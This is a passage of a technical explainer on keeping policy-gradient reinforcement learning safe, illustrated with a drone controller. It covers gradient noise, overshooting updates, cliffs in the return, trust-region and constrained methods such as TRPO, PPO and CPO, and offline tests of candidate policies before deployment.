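The barrier can have gaps even when the flight is endless and undiscounted. *Policy Gradient-based Algorithms for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) notes that an unstable controller has a finite cost if the starting state doesn't set off the unstable motion. For example, a drone that starts every test exactly on target in still air has no height error at any gain. Varying the starting states solves this problem, and Fazel and colleagues assume that they vary. The problem is harder to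 fix when the controller works from partial, noisy measurements. According to *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023), the cost of such a controller can approach a finite value at the edge of stability, and at some points on the edge the limit depends on the direction of approach.

### Noisy gradient estimates

An engineer training a real drone has to estimate the gradient from flights. Fazel and colleagues also analysed this case, using an algorithm that flies the drone with slightly altered gains and compares the costs. Given enough flights, the algorithm comes close to the best controller with a probability above $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, or about 95% for a drone with three. They proved that the number of flights needed grows only polynomially with the relevant properties of the system, but didn't try to minimise that number.

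Ordinary training uses small batches, which a single crash can dominate. In the worked example of a REINFORCE update, one time step from a flight with a return of −8 raised $k_p$ from 0.4 to 0.405. If that flight had later crashed and scored −100, the same random draw would have lowered $k_p$ to 0.175, even if the draw had nothing to do with the crash. Averaging over more flights shrinks both changes by the same factor, so the change from the crashed flight is still 45 times as large.

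Ilyas and colleagues measured how far noise turns the gradient away from its true direction. They studied PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a related policy-gradient algorithm, on simulated walking robots. For the humanoid robot, they computed a reference gradient from ten million recorded actions and measured the cosine of the angle between it and estimates from smaller samples. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, a small enough step along the estimate would lower the return.

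With about 2,000 recorded actions, the usual batch size, the gradient estimates matched the reference poorly, and some cosines were zero or negative. The match was worse on harder tasks and later in training. The policies still improved, presumably because small steps in the right direction add up over many updates. But that doesn't prevent a single update near the edge of the safe region from leaving it. If the cosine is 0.1, the step moves the parameters about ten times as far perpendicular to the true gradient as along it.

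PPO and TRPO maximise a surrogate objective, a formula that estimates from recorded data how much better a changed policy would do. Ilyas and colleagues found a second problem later in training, when steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. With several orders of magnitude more data, the mismatch largely disappeared for TRPO but not for PPO.

Those results are now eight years old, but recent measurements also find very noisy gradients. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared estimated and reference gradients on two simulated control tasks, using about two million flights for each reference. They found that a simple formula predicts the average cosine for a batch of $B$ flights:

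$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

The noise scale, $\nu$, is roughly the number of flights at which noise stops dominating the estimate. The constant $c$ is the cosine reached with unlimited data, and it equals 1 if the estimate has no systematic error. The formula's median error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 0.015 on a pendulum.

Longer flights gave much noisier gradient estimates. Wei and colleagues measured $\nu$ for GRPO, an algorithm whose baseline is the average return of several flights from the same start. As flights went from 5 steps to 200, $\nu$ rose from 13 to 533 on the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. If $c$ is 1, a batch of 20 HalfCheetah flights of 200 steps has an expected cosine of 0.07, and a cosine of 0.7 takes about 4,000 flights. The simulated robots received their whole reward at the end of the flight,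 so the exact numbers may not apply to a drone that earns a reward at every step. Short training flights reduce the noise but hide slow instabilities, so an engineer can't choose the flight length by gradient noise alone.

PPO trains a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, partly to reduce noise. The critic's mistakes also bias the direction of PPO's estimate, and collecting more data for each update would not correct this bias. On HalfCheetah, PPO's estimate had a lower noise scale than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons, but its $c$ was always lower because of the bias. The bias grew during training when PPO relied heavily on the critic.

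Reusing data adds another bias. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch, and by the later passes the policy differs from the one that collected the data. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) measures the effect using the KL divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. In one test, the cosine between PPO's gradient and the correct one fell to 0.20 when the average divergence reached about 0.33. Fully correcting for the mismatch removes the bias but makes the gradient estimate much noisier, with about ten times PPO's variance in that test.

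*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) showed that in certain chaotic systems the return varies so roughly with the policy parameters that it has no well-defined gradient. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the double pendulum as an example of such a system and the ordinary pendulum as one that is not. Random actions smooth the return by averaging over nearby behaviour, which helps to explain why policy gradients can still work on such tasks. The smoothed return may differ from the return of the same policy run without random actions, so the version an engineer deploys needs its own tests.

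### Steps that go too far

Even an accurate gradient describes only policies close to the current one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the sampled flights "local evidence" about the policy that produced them. If the step is too large, the new policy may favour actions that did well only by luck, or reach states the old policy never visited.

Many training programs add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. A common rule is

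$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + \alpha g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + m$$

Suppose $\alpha g$ has been 0.01 for many updates, so $m$ has built up to 0.1. When $k_p$ reaches 4.7, the gradient drops to zero. Without momentum, $k_p$ would stay at 4.7, but momentum keeps raising it by 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and so on. It crosses the stability limit on the fourth update and ends at 5.6.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, also divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. Its usual settings average the gradient over about 10 updates and the squared gradient over about 1,000. After a long run of small gradients, the estimate is too low when large gradients return, so steps can briefly be more than six times their normal length. Something like this could happen when a drone that has flown well for hours meets its first strong gust.

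A racing experiment suggests that collapse can have causes other than this mismatch. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a PPO driver reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps, then became unstable after 600,000. The researchers suspected Adam, citing earlier work on sudden large weight changes when the training data shift. They set both of Adam's averaging periods to about 100 updates, which prevents the mismatch. With this change, the driver learned faster, passing 700 in under 100,000 steps, but it also collapsed quickly.

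Other researchers have seen PPO fail after long periods of successful training. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports that PPO with standard, tuned settings collapsed on the Atari game Phoenix after 200 million training steps. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), PPO with Adam gradually lost performance on several simulated robots, while the difference between successive policies grew. Clipping the network's weights to fixed bounds kept that difference small and let learning continue. The paper shows only the robots on which PPO collapsed, so its results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

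A low learning rate doesn't guarantee short steps either, because a step's length also depends on the size of the gradient. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained REINFORCE to bid in simulated auctions with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. All three runs improved briefly and then collapsed. When the researchers rescaled every step to a nearly constant length, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run at every length they tested. Step length therefore played a large part in those collapses.

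### Learning from failed flights

The auctions also show why a policy can stay bad after one wrong step. Each simulated run consisted of five auctions, and any bid below 5 lost. Bids just above 5 were the most profitable, so learning moved the bids down towards 5. If an update moved nearly all of them below 5, every run returned zero. REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies each score by the return, so its estimated gradient was then exactly zero, and the policy could not recover unless a rare bid won.

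Kumar and colleagues started the bids at around 10 to make sure early runs had useful data. A second algorithm, an actor-critic, learned well in all three runs at a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there for the rest of its 500 rounds. At $10^{-9}$ it didn't collapse in that time, but it had learned too little for the result to show whether it would be stable in the long term. Some actor-critic runs still collapsed even when the length of updates was limited. Near one collapse, the critic's errors had made losing bids look better than winning ones, or the reverse, and shorter updates wouldn't have corrected the direction.

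A drone can get stuck in much the same way. Suppose that after a bad update every flight ends on the floor within a second and scores −100. At first, the baseline is still perhaps −10 because it reflects earlier flights, so each action in the failed flights has a weight of −90. These large weights magnify the noise in the gradient and may move the parameters further from a good policy. Once the baseline falls to −100, all the weights are zero and learning stops. A reward for each moment in the air would help, because longer failed flights would then score higher.

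A drone that tumbles as soon as it takes off also records no data about hovering, so an update that helps it recover from tumbling may make it worse at hovering. On a real drone, each attempt to learn from failure may also break a propeller. Reloading the last good parameters is usually safer than training through a collapse, though it doesn't prevent the next bad update.

### How much one update changes behaviour

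In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) counted how many of an agent's choices change after a single update. Their agents learned Atari games with variants of DQN, which is not a policy-gradient method. A DQN network predicts the value of each action, and the agent normally takes the one with the highest prediction, called the greedy action. One update, based on 32 recorded moves, changed the greedy action in about 10% of game states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change that large would take, the median answer was 1,000.

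This churn continued at about 5% per update late in training, when the scores had stopped changing, so most of the changes did little harm. Some were useful because they made the agents try different actions. Keeping the training data or the prediction targets fixed hardly reduced the churn. It dropped sharply only when the researchers froze most of the network and trained a linear function on top.

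The 10% figure doesn't apply directly to a drone. If two actions have nearly equal predicted values, a tiny change in the network can reverse their order, whereas a drone's thrust command usually shifts gradually. PPO still has some churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) measured it on simulated robots and found that penalizing churn improved the final return in most cases.

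Small changes in a policy's actions can also have large effects over many steps. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, studied this in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. This isn't policy-gradient learning either, because the training loss measures only how much the network's actions differ from the expert's. They made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each and a simulator in which only the starting position was random. The loss fell smoothly, but the return of a simulated walking robot rose and fell sharply, even between consecutive updates.

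Small updates lead to a crash through feedback. A slightly wrong action puts the robot in a slightly different position, which leads to a different action at the next step. If the error grows by 1% per step, it is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. The training loss compares one action at a time, so it does not measure this growth.

Block and colleagues tried 278 changes to the training setup to find where the initial errors came from. The swings persisted with larger networks, other architectures, standard regularisation and fresh expert data at every update. Much larger batches and lower learning rates reduced them, which points to noise in the gradient. Running the robot on a moving average of the network's recent weights also reduced them, with almost no extra computation. A policy-gradient algorithm does measure the return, but it would face the same feedback in the robot.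 *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) reports a related effect in PPO, where updating the same policy on different batches led to widely different returns.

### Cliffs in the return

*Cliff Diving* (2022) reports the most direct test of whether policy-gradient updates fall into bad regions. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues estimated the gradient accurately, using a million simulation steps, then moved a policy's parameters along it and measured the return at each point. In nearly every task, they occasionally found a cliff, where the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. Some of the steepest cliffs were in simple balancing tasks.

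They then chose 12 saved policies next to a cliff and 12 that were not. They defined a cliff as a drop in return of at least half within a short distance, where the drop was also at least a quarter of the full range seen in that task. From each policy, they ran a few updates with PPO and with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm without PPO's limit on policy changes. They repeated this 10 times and measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after the updates. The table gives the average percentage change.

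| Steps per update | Learning rate | A2C, cliff | A2C, other | PPO, cliff | PPO, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.000001 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.0001 | −4 | 2.3 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 128 | 0.5 | −8.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.000001 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.0001 | −7.0 | 4.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.01 | −3.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
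| 2,048 | 0.5 | −3.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

A2C lost return near cliffs in all eight settings and gained return elsewhere in seven. This is good evidence that the cliffs are real and that updates can go over them. But the losses don't rise steadily with the learning rate. With 128 steps per update, A2C lost 4% at a rate of 0.0001, 0.3% at 0.01, and 8.5% at 0.5, so larger updates can't fully explain the losses.

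Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs, but their results fit another explanation: PPO hardly changed the policies. If PPO had learned normally while avoiding cliffs, it should have improved the other 12 policies, as A2C usually did, but its best average gain on them was 0.4%. Its return didn't change noticeably even at a learning rate of 0.5, which is 5,000 times higher than 0.0001. Measuring how far each algorithm moved the policy would have helped to separate the two explanations.

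The researchers also chose some of the learning rates and batch sizes so that the updates would reach the cliffs. They acknowledge that the experiment shows that cliffs can do harm, but not how often they do so in well-tuned training. The experiment also does not identify which part of PPO made the difference. The researchers note earlier evidence that much of PPO's advantage over older algorithms comes from its settings and implementation details rather than from its limit on policy changes.

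## Limiting the size of each update

A shorter step is the simplest protection against a bad update, and for some policies an engineer can calculate how short it has to be. The calculation uses a constant $L$ that limits how quickly the gradient changes: moving the parameters by a distance $x$ changes the gradient by at most $Lx$. If such a constant exists, every update satisfies

$$J(\theta+\alpha g) \ge J(\theta) + \alpha\,\langle \nabla J, g\rangle - \frac{L}{2}\,\alpha^2 \lVert g\rVert^2$$

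Here $\langle \nabla J, g\rangle$ is the inner product of the true gradient and the estimate, so the middle term is the gain under a linear approximation of $J$. The last term is the largest amount that curvature can subtract from that gain.

Suppose the estimate is exact, the gradient has length 2, and $L = 10$. The guaranteed gain is then $4\alpha - 20\alpha^2$. It is largest at a step size of 0.1, where it equals 0.2. It falls to zero at a step size of 0.2, and with longer steps the return may rise or fall.

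Noise in the gradient estimate makes the safe step size much smaller. If an unbiased estimate has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, it is about ten times as long as the true gradient, because nearly all of it is noise. The guaranteed gain becomes $4\alpha - 2{,}000\alpha^2$, which reaches zero at a step size of 0.002 instead of 0.2.

$L$ can also be very large. For a bell-curve policy whose mean is a weighted sum of measurements, one valid value is

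$$L = \frac{2M^2R}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $M$ is the greatest length of the list of measurements and $R$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, in one time step. With $M = R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $L$ is 2 million and the best guaranteed step size is 0.0000005. The formula also needs a cap on the rewards. The linear-quadratic cost has no cap, and no single $L$ works for it near the edge of stability.

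The guarantee covers only the average return, which can rise even as crashes become more common. Steady improvement keeps a drone safe only if every unsafe policy has a lower return than the drone's initial safe policy.

### Choosing the step and the batch together

An engineer can estimate the gradient more accurately by flying more, but each extra flight takes time and causes wear. In *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) choose the step size and the number of flights together, to maximize the guaranteed gain per flight.

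Suppose that after $N$ flights the error in the gradient is at most $e/\sqrt{N}$ with high probability. Applying the same rule to the smoothness bound gives

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2L}, \qquad N = \frac{4e^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The drone flies until the error is no more than half the length of the estimated gradient, then takes half the step that would be best for an exact gradient. This guarantees a gain of at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/(8L)$. With $e = 20$, $L = 10$ and a gradient of length 2, the update takes 400 flights and guarantees a gain of 0.05. When the gradient's length shrinks to 0.2, the next update takes 40,000 flights and guarantees a gain of 0.0005.

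The 2017 method is more cautious. It bounds the error in each parameter's slope separately and changes only the parameter with the steepest estimated slope. If $e$ now describes the error in a single slope, each update needs about 12.7 times $e^2$ divided by the square of the steepest slope, measured in trajectories. If each bound fails with probability $p$, the guarantee for a policy with $m$ parameters holds with probability $(1-p)^m$. For a drone with two gains and $p = 0.05$, that is about 90%. With 5,636 parameters, $p$ would have to be about 0.000009 to reach 95%. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, because it assumes that the policy's mean action is a weighted sum of fixed features.

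That probability also applies to only one update. If each of 1,000 updates independently has a 1% chance of making the policy worse, at least one almost certainly will. Lowering $p$ requires more flights, and how many more depends on the statistical inequality used to calculate $e$. With Chebyshev's inequality, the number of flights grows in proportion to $1/p$. With Hoeffding's inequality, it grows only with the logarithm of $2/p$, but an engineer has to know the full range of possible gradient estimates. The range that Papini and colleagues could prove was so wide that this version learned very slowly.

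Their test task had a single gain to learn. They first tried fixed settings, starting near the best gain with $\sigma = 0.5$. With batches of 100 runs, only 50% to 58% of updates improved the policy, even with very short steps. With batches of 10,000 runs, at least 96% did. But with $\sigma = 1$ and the longest step size, the share of updates that improved the policy fell from 50% with 100 runs to 24% with 10,000. The step was probably too long, so a more accurate gradient overshot the best gain more consistently.

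The adaptive method then used 30 million runs on this one-parameter task, which would take a real drone more than nine years at ten seconds a run. Every update improved the policy, even with $p$ set to 0.95, which theoretically guarantees improvement only 5% of the time, so the method is extremely conservative on this task. Papini and colleagues suggest setting $p$ high in practice to speed up learning, but doing so gives up nearly all of the guarantee.

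### Measuring how far the policy moves

A step size limits the change in the parameters, but a crash depends on the change in behaviour. In the two-weight network, two updates of the same length raised the gain from 4 to 5.29 and from 4 to 7.21. The KL divergence compares the action probabilities instead. For two bell curves with the same spread and means $\mu$ and $\mu'$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(\mu' - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

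When the drone is 0.25 metres from its target and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the first update has a KL divergence of 0.21 and the second 1.29. A KL limit of 0.01 would reject both, because it lets the mean command move by only 14% of $\sigma$, no matter which weights produce the change.

TRPO applies such a limit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from the surrogate objective for a candidate policy $\theta'$:

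$$S(\theta') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

The advantage, $A(s,a)$, is how much more return action $a$ brings than the current policy's average action in state $s$. The ratio corrects for the candidate choosing different actions. Nothing corrects for the candidate reaching different states, so the estimate is reliable only if the two policies are similar. Schulman and colleagues proved that

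$$J(\theta') - J(\theta) \ge S(\theta') - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}(s), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. If the right-hand side is positive, the candidate is certain to be better.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600. To keep the subtracted term below 1, the mean command could move by no more than about 0.7% of $\sigma$ in any state. Such steps are too short to be useful, so TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, $\delta$, on the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the maximum over all states. It also estimates the advantages from data, although the proof assumes they are known exactly. All the robot experiments in the TRPO paper used $\delta = 0.01$.

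TRPO approximates the surrogate linearly and the KL divergence quadratically, then calculates the best step within the limit. If necessary, it shortens that step until the candidate is acceptable on the recorded data. In simulation, TRPO produced policies that made a swimmer, a hopper and a walking robot move. A natural policy gradient with a fixed penalty never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, even with a tuned step size.

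PPO avoids the cost of calculating a KL limit, as *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. If $r$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, a common version of PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. The objective stops rising once an action that did better than average is 20% more likely than before, or one that did worse is 20% less likely. For an action one $\sigma$ above the mean, the ratio reaches 1.2 when the mean has moved about a fifth of $\sigma$ towards the action.

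*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes PPO as penalising changes that move the ratio away from 1. Clipping is weaker than a penalty because the objective for a good action is flat above a ratio of 1.2, so it does not pull the ratio back. Other actions in the batch, or momentum, can push the ratio further. This is another reason to doubt that clipping alone kept PPO away from the cliffs in *Cliff Diving*.

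### Adding a limit on cost

Many short steps can still take a drone into the unsafe region if the return rises in that direction. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a limit on average cost to TRPO. Their algorithm, CPO, looks for the candidate with the highest surrogate return that also satisfies

$$J_C(\theta) + S_C(\theta') \le d, \qquad \overline{D}_{\text{KL}} \le \delta$$

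$J_C(\theta)$ is the current policy's average discounted cost, $S_C(\theta')$ is the surrogate with costs in place of rewards, and $\overline{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence.

Suppose the drone averages a cost of 4 per flight, the limit is 5, and the data suggest that raising $k_p$ by 1 would add 10 to the cost. CPO would let $k_p$ rise by at most 0.1. This limit assumes that the cost rises in a straight line, so if the cost curves upward, as it does near the edge of stability in an endless flight, the drone will exceed the cost limit.

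A bad estimate can also leave the drone so far over the cost limit that no step within the trust region brings it back. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids this special case. It first takes a step that improves the reward, then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. The distance can be measured as KL divergence or as ordinary distance between parameters, and each worked better on some tasks.

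Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how far one CPO update can exceed the allowed cost:

$$J_C(\theta') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions.

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound rules out no policy. The paper's experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$, which raises the allowed excess to about 5,600 and the maximum total cost to 200.

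At $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 requires a $\delta$ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller. A policy that changes little in every state would have a smaller $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.007 to guarantee an excess of at most 10. An engineer can't measure $\varepsilon$ from a batch of flights, because it depends on every possible state. Another limitation is that the bound applies to the exact solution of CPO's optimisation problem, but the program solves an approximation built from sampled data.

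The evidence for CPO is therefore experimental. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, four-legged robot and humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower strip. In another, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost close to its limit in every task, and almost exactly to the limit in the simplest ones.

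To leave a safety margin, they usually added a second cost, the predicted probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This nearly eliminated the remaining violations of the original limit. But the published curves average 5 or 10 training runs, so violations in individual runs could be missed. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of data. At 50 commands a second, 100,000 steps would take 33 minutes of flight.

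### Penalties that adjust themselves

The usual alternative to CPO is a Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty for cost and adjusts its weight, $\lambda$, during training:

$$\text{maximise } J(\theta) - \lambda\,(J_C(\theta) - d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_C(\theta) - d)\big)$$

The penalty grows while the cost is above its limit and shrinks while the cost is below it, at a rate set by $\beta$. According to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), the method ensures safety once training has converged but does not guarantee that earlier policies are safe.

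The penalty weight $\lambda$ can take many updates to catch up with a rising cost. In the circle task with the four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a fixed weight of 1 was too weak to restrain the cost, while a weight of 5 was so strong that the robot never learned to earn any reward. Their Lagrangian method started at $\lambda = 0$ with a rate of 0.01. If the cost stayed 5 above its limit, $\lambda$ would take 20 updates just to reach 1. The robot kept roughly to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then the cost rose faster than the penalty could respond.

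Starting with a very large $\lambda$ kept the point mass within its limit, but the return could be much lower. It might not have helped the four-legged robot, because $\lambda$ could have fallen again by the time the robot learned to run.

CPO did better than the Lagrangian method in these experiments, but some of the same researchers moved away from it after later tests. In 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for measuring how safely algorithms learn. In each task, a point robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without running into hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, used these tasks to compare the two approaches. CPO tended to exceed its cost limits, while Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO came closer to theirs but earned less reward.

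Achiam (2021) writes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the benchmark revealed "the limits of CPO". His group then worked on improving Lagrangian methods. The standard rule for $\lambda$ works like the integral term of a PID controller and tends to overshoot and oscillate in the same way. Adding a term that responds to the current excess cost damped these oscillations, and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising could prevent overshoot. Achiam reports that the combined method was much more stable in Safety Gym than the standard Lagrangian method.

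An algorithm can violate its cost limit many times during training and still finish within it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many comparisons report only the final policy's return and cost. For a real drone, the average cost over all of training matters more.

### A large change in a rare state

The main objection to limiting the average KL divergence is that the average can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in a rare and dangerous state. Suppose the drone spends 0.1% of its time just above the floor. An update that changed the policy only in those states could have a KL divergence of 10 there and still average 0.01. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the mean command could shift by 2.2 m/s², more than the thrust shortfall that put the drone on the floor in the earlier example. If the batch includes no flights near the floor, the measured average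 omits those states.

Achiam and colleagues proved that limiting the average change in a policy also limits how much the mix of visited states can change. A tight enough limit therefore prevents a new policy from suddenly spending all its time near the floor. But a limit of 0.01 is far too loose to guarantee this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their formula gives an upper bound of about 14 on the difference between the two mixes of states, although the largest possible difference is 2.

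Schulman and colleagues tested the objection by running TRPO with a limit on the maximum KL divergence, which they could do only on cart-pole, a simple task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Learning was somewhat slower, and they concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect to limiting the maximum. This evidence is weak because their policy was a linear rule with six parameters. Such a rule can't change much in one rare state without changing in many others, but a large neural network can. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns training with automatically checkable rewards, still replaces the maximum with a batch average because the maximum is impractical to compute.

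A Lyapunov function offers a way to limit the cost state by state. For this purpose, the function $\Lambda(s)$ acts as a budget for all future cost from state $s$. The policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\,\Lambda(s')\big] \le \Lambda(s)$$

in every state, where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $s'$ is the next state. Adding these inequalities along a flight shows that the total discounted cost can't, on average, exceed the budget at the start. In a state with a budget of 2, for example, an action that costs 1 and leads to a state with a budget of 1.5 breaks the rule, because $1 + 0.99 \times 1.5$ is about 2.5. The rule applies near the floor however rarely the drone goes there.

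In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues use such budgets to correct updates during training. Their algorithms move either the policy's parameters or its individual actions to the nearest values that satisfy an approximate form of the rule. The algorithms must learn the budgets from data and can check them only in sampled states, so the researchers aim for "near-safe" policies. If the drone has never flown near the floor, the learned budget there may be wrong.

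*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) proposes making updates more pessimistic where data are scarce. The method first uses the gradient to estimate which policy is worst within a small KL distance of the current one, and moves the parameters to it. It then calculates a new gradient there, returns to the original parameters, and takes a normal trust-region step along the new gradient.

They show that this amounts to planning for an unlucky but plausible error in the current parameters. If the training data are equivalent to $n$ independent samples, an error at the 5th percentile corresponds to a KL distance of about $1.35/n$, so less data means a larger distance and more caution. Consecutive moments of a flight are too similar to count as independent samples, which leaves $n$ unknown, so the main experiments use a fixed distance that the researchers tune.

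For a Gaussian policy in a single state, SHAPO gives more weight to rare actions that go badly and less to rare actions that go well. With a KL distance of 0.005, a bad action three $\sigma$ from the mean influences the update about 30% more than usual, and a good action at the same distance influences it about 24% less. Actions within one $\sigma$ of the mean have almost the same influence as usual. A rare action that nearly crashed the drone would therefore affect the update more than one that happened to score well.

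SHAPO was tested as an addition to several existing algorithms, including CPO and a PID Lagrangian method, on two Safety Gym tasks and two simulated walking robots, with five training runs each. In each case, it improved the return, the safety record or both. It also made episodes with unusually high costs less common. Measuring the first, pessimistic step by ordinary parameter distance instead of KL divergence gave consistently worse results, which supports measuring distance between policies.

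Mani and colleagues tuned SHAPO's own settings but left the original algorithms' settings unchanged, which may have favoured their method. SHAPO also does not guarantee safety. It computes both of its gradients from the same recorded flights, so states that the drone never visited do not directly affect either gradient.

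## Testing a candidate policy before it is used

A limit on step size restricts how far an update moves the policy but doesn't check whether the new policy is safe, so an engineer can add that check. The training program calculates new parameters, $\theta'$, and before loading them onto the drone, it estimates how the candidate policy would behave, using recorded flights or a model of the drone. If the estimate meets the safety condition with enough margin, the drone receives the new parameters. If it doesn't, the drone keeps flying with $\theta$ while the engineer collects more data, shortens the step or tries another update.

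The test can fail by passing a dangerous candidate or by rejecting a good one. A test that rejected everything would keep the drone as safe as before, but the drone would never improve. A useful test therefore has to accept good updates, and do so with a practical amount of data.

### Testing on recorded flights

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a test that needs only recorded runs. The user chooses a minimum average return and an error probability, $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm outputs either a new policy or "no solution found". It outputs a policy whose true average return is below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. In their experiments, the minimum was the estimated performance of the starting policy.

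The algorithm searches for a candidate policy using a fifth of the recorded runs, then tests only that candidate on the other four fifths. It keeps the two sets separate because a search through many policies tends to find some that look good only by luck. If it tested two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of an error could reach 10%. Searching through thousands of policies with the test data would make the guarantee worthless.

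The recorded flights come from the old policy, so the program has to reweight them. It gives each flight an importance weight:

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the candidate would have been twice as likely as the old policy to take the actions in a flight, that flight's return $R$ gets a weight $w$ of 2. The physics terms cancel in $w$, as they do in REINFORCE, so the method needs no model of the drone. The average of $wR$ over the old flights is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average return.

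An unbiased estimate can still be far too high, so the test uses a lower bound instead. Thomas and colleagues tried three ways to calculate one. Only the first, a concentration inequality, provides a strict guarantee. It caps very large values of $wR$ and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution, except that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second, a t-test, assumes that the average follows a bell curve. The third, a bootstrap, recalculates the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data. In 100,000 trials on artificial data with a long upper tail, the concentration inequality never gave a bound that was too high, although the allowed error rate was 5%. The t-test's error rate approached 5% as the amount of data grew, and the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

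That guarantee requires a lot of data. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the concentration inequality needed 900 runs to approve an improvement. Limiting how far the candidate could differ from the starting policy reduced this to 400. With the bootstrap and repeated rounds of testing and data collection, 50 runs could be enough. Thomas and colleagues found wrong approvals in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and in none on a small grid puzzle and an advertising task.

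For a drone, an engineer would want a bound on the crash rate as well as on average return. The same test can provide both if it is also run with each flight scored 1 when the drone survives and 0 when it crashes. It has to estimate the survival rate rather than the crash rate because, if none of the recorded flights crashed, the weighted estimate of the crash rate is zero for every candidate, however dangerous. The lower bound on survival still falls as the weights become more uneven.

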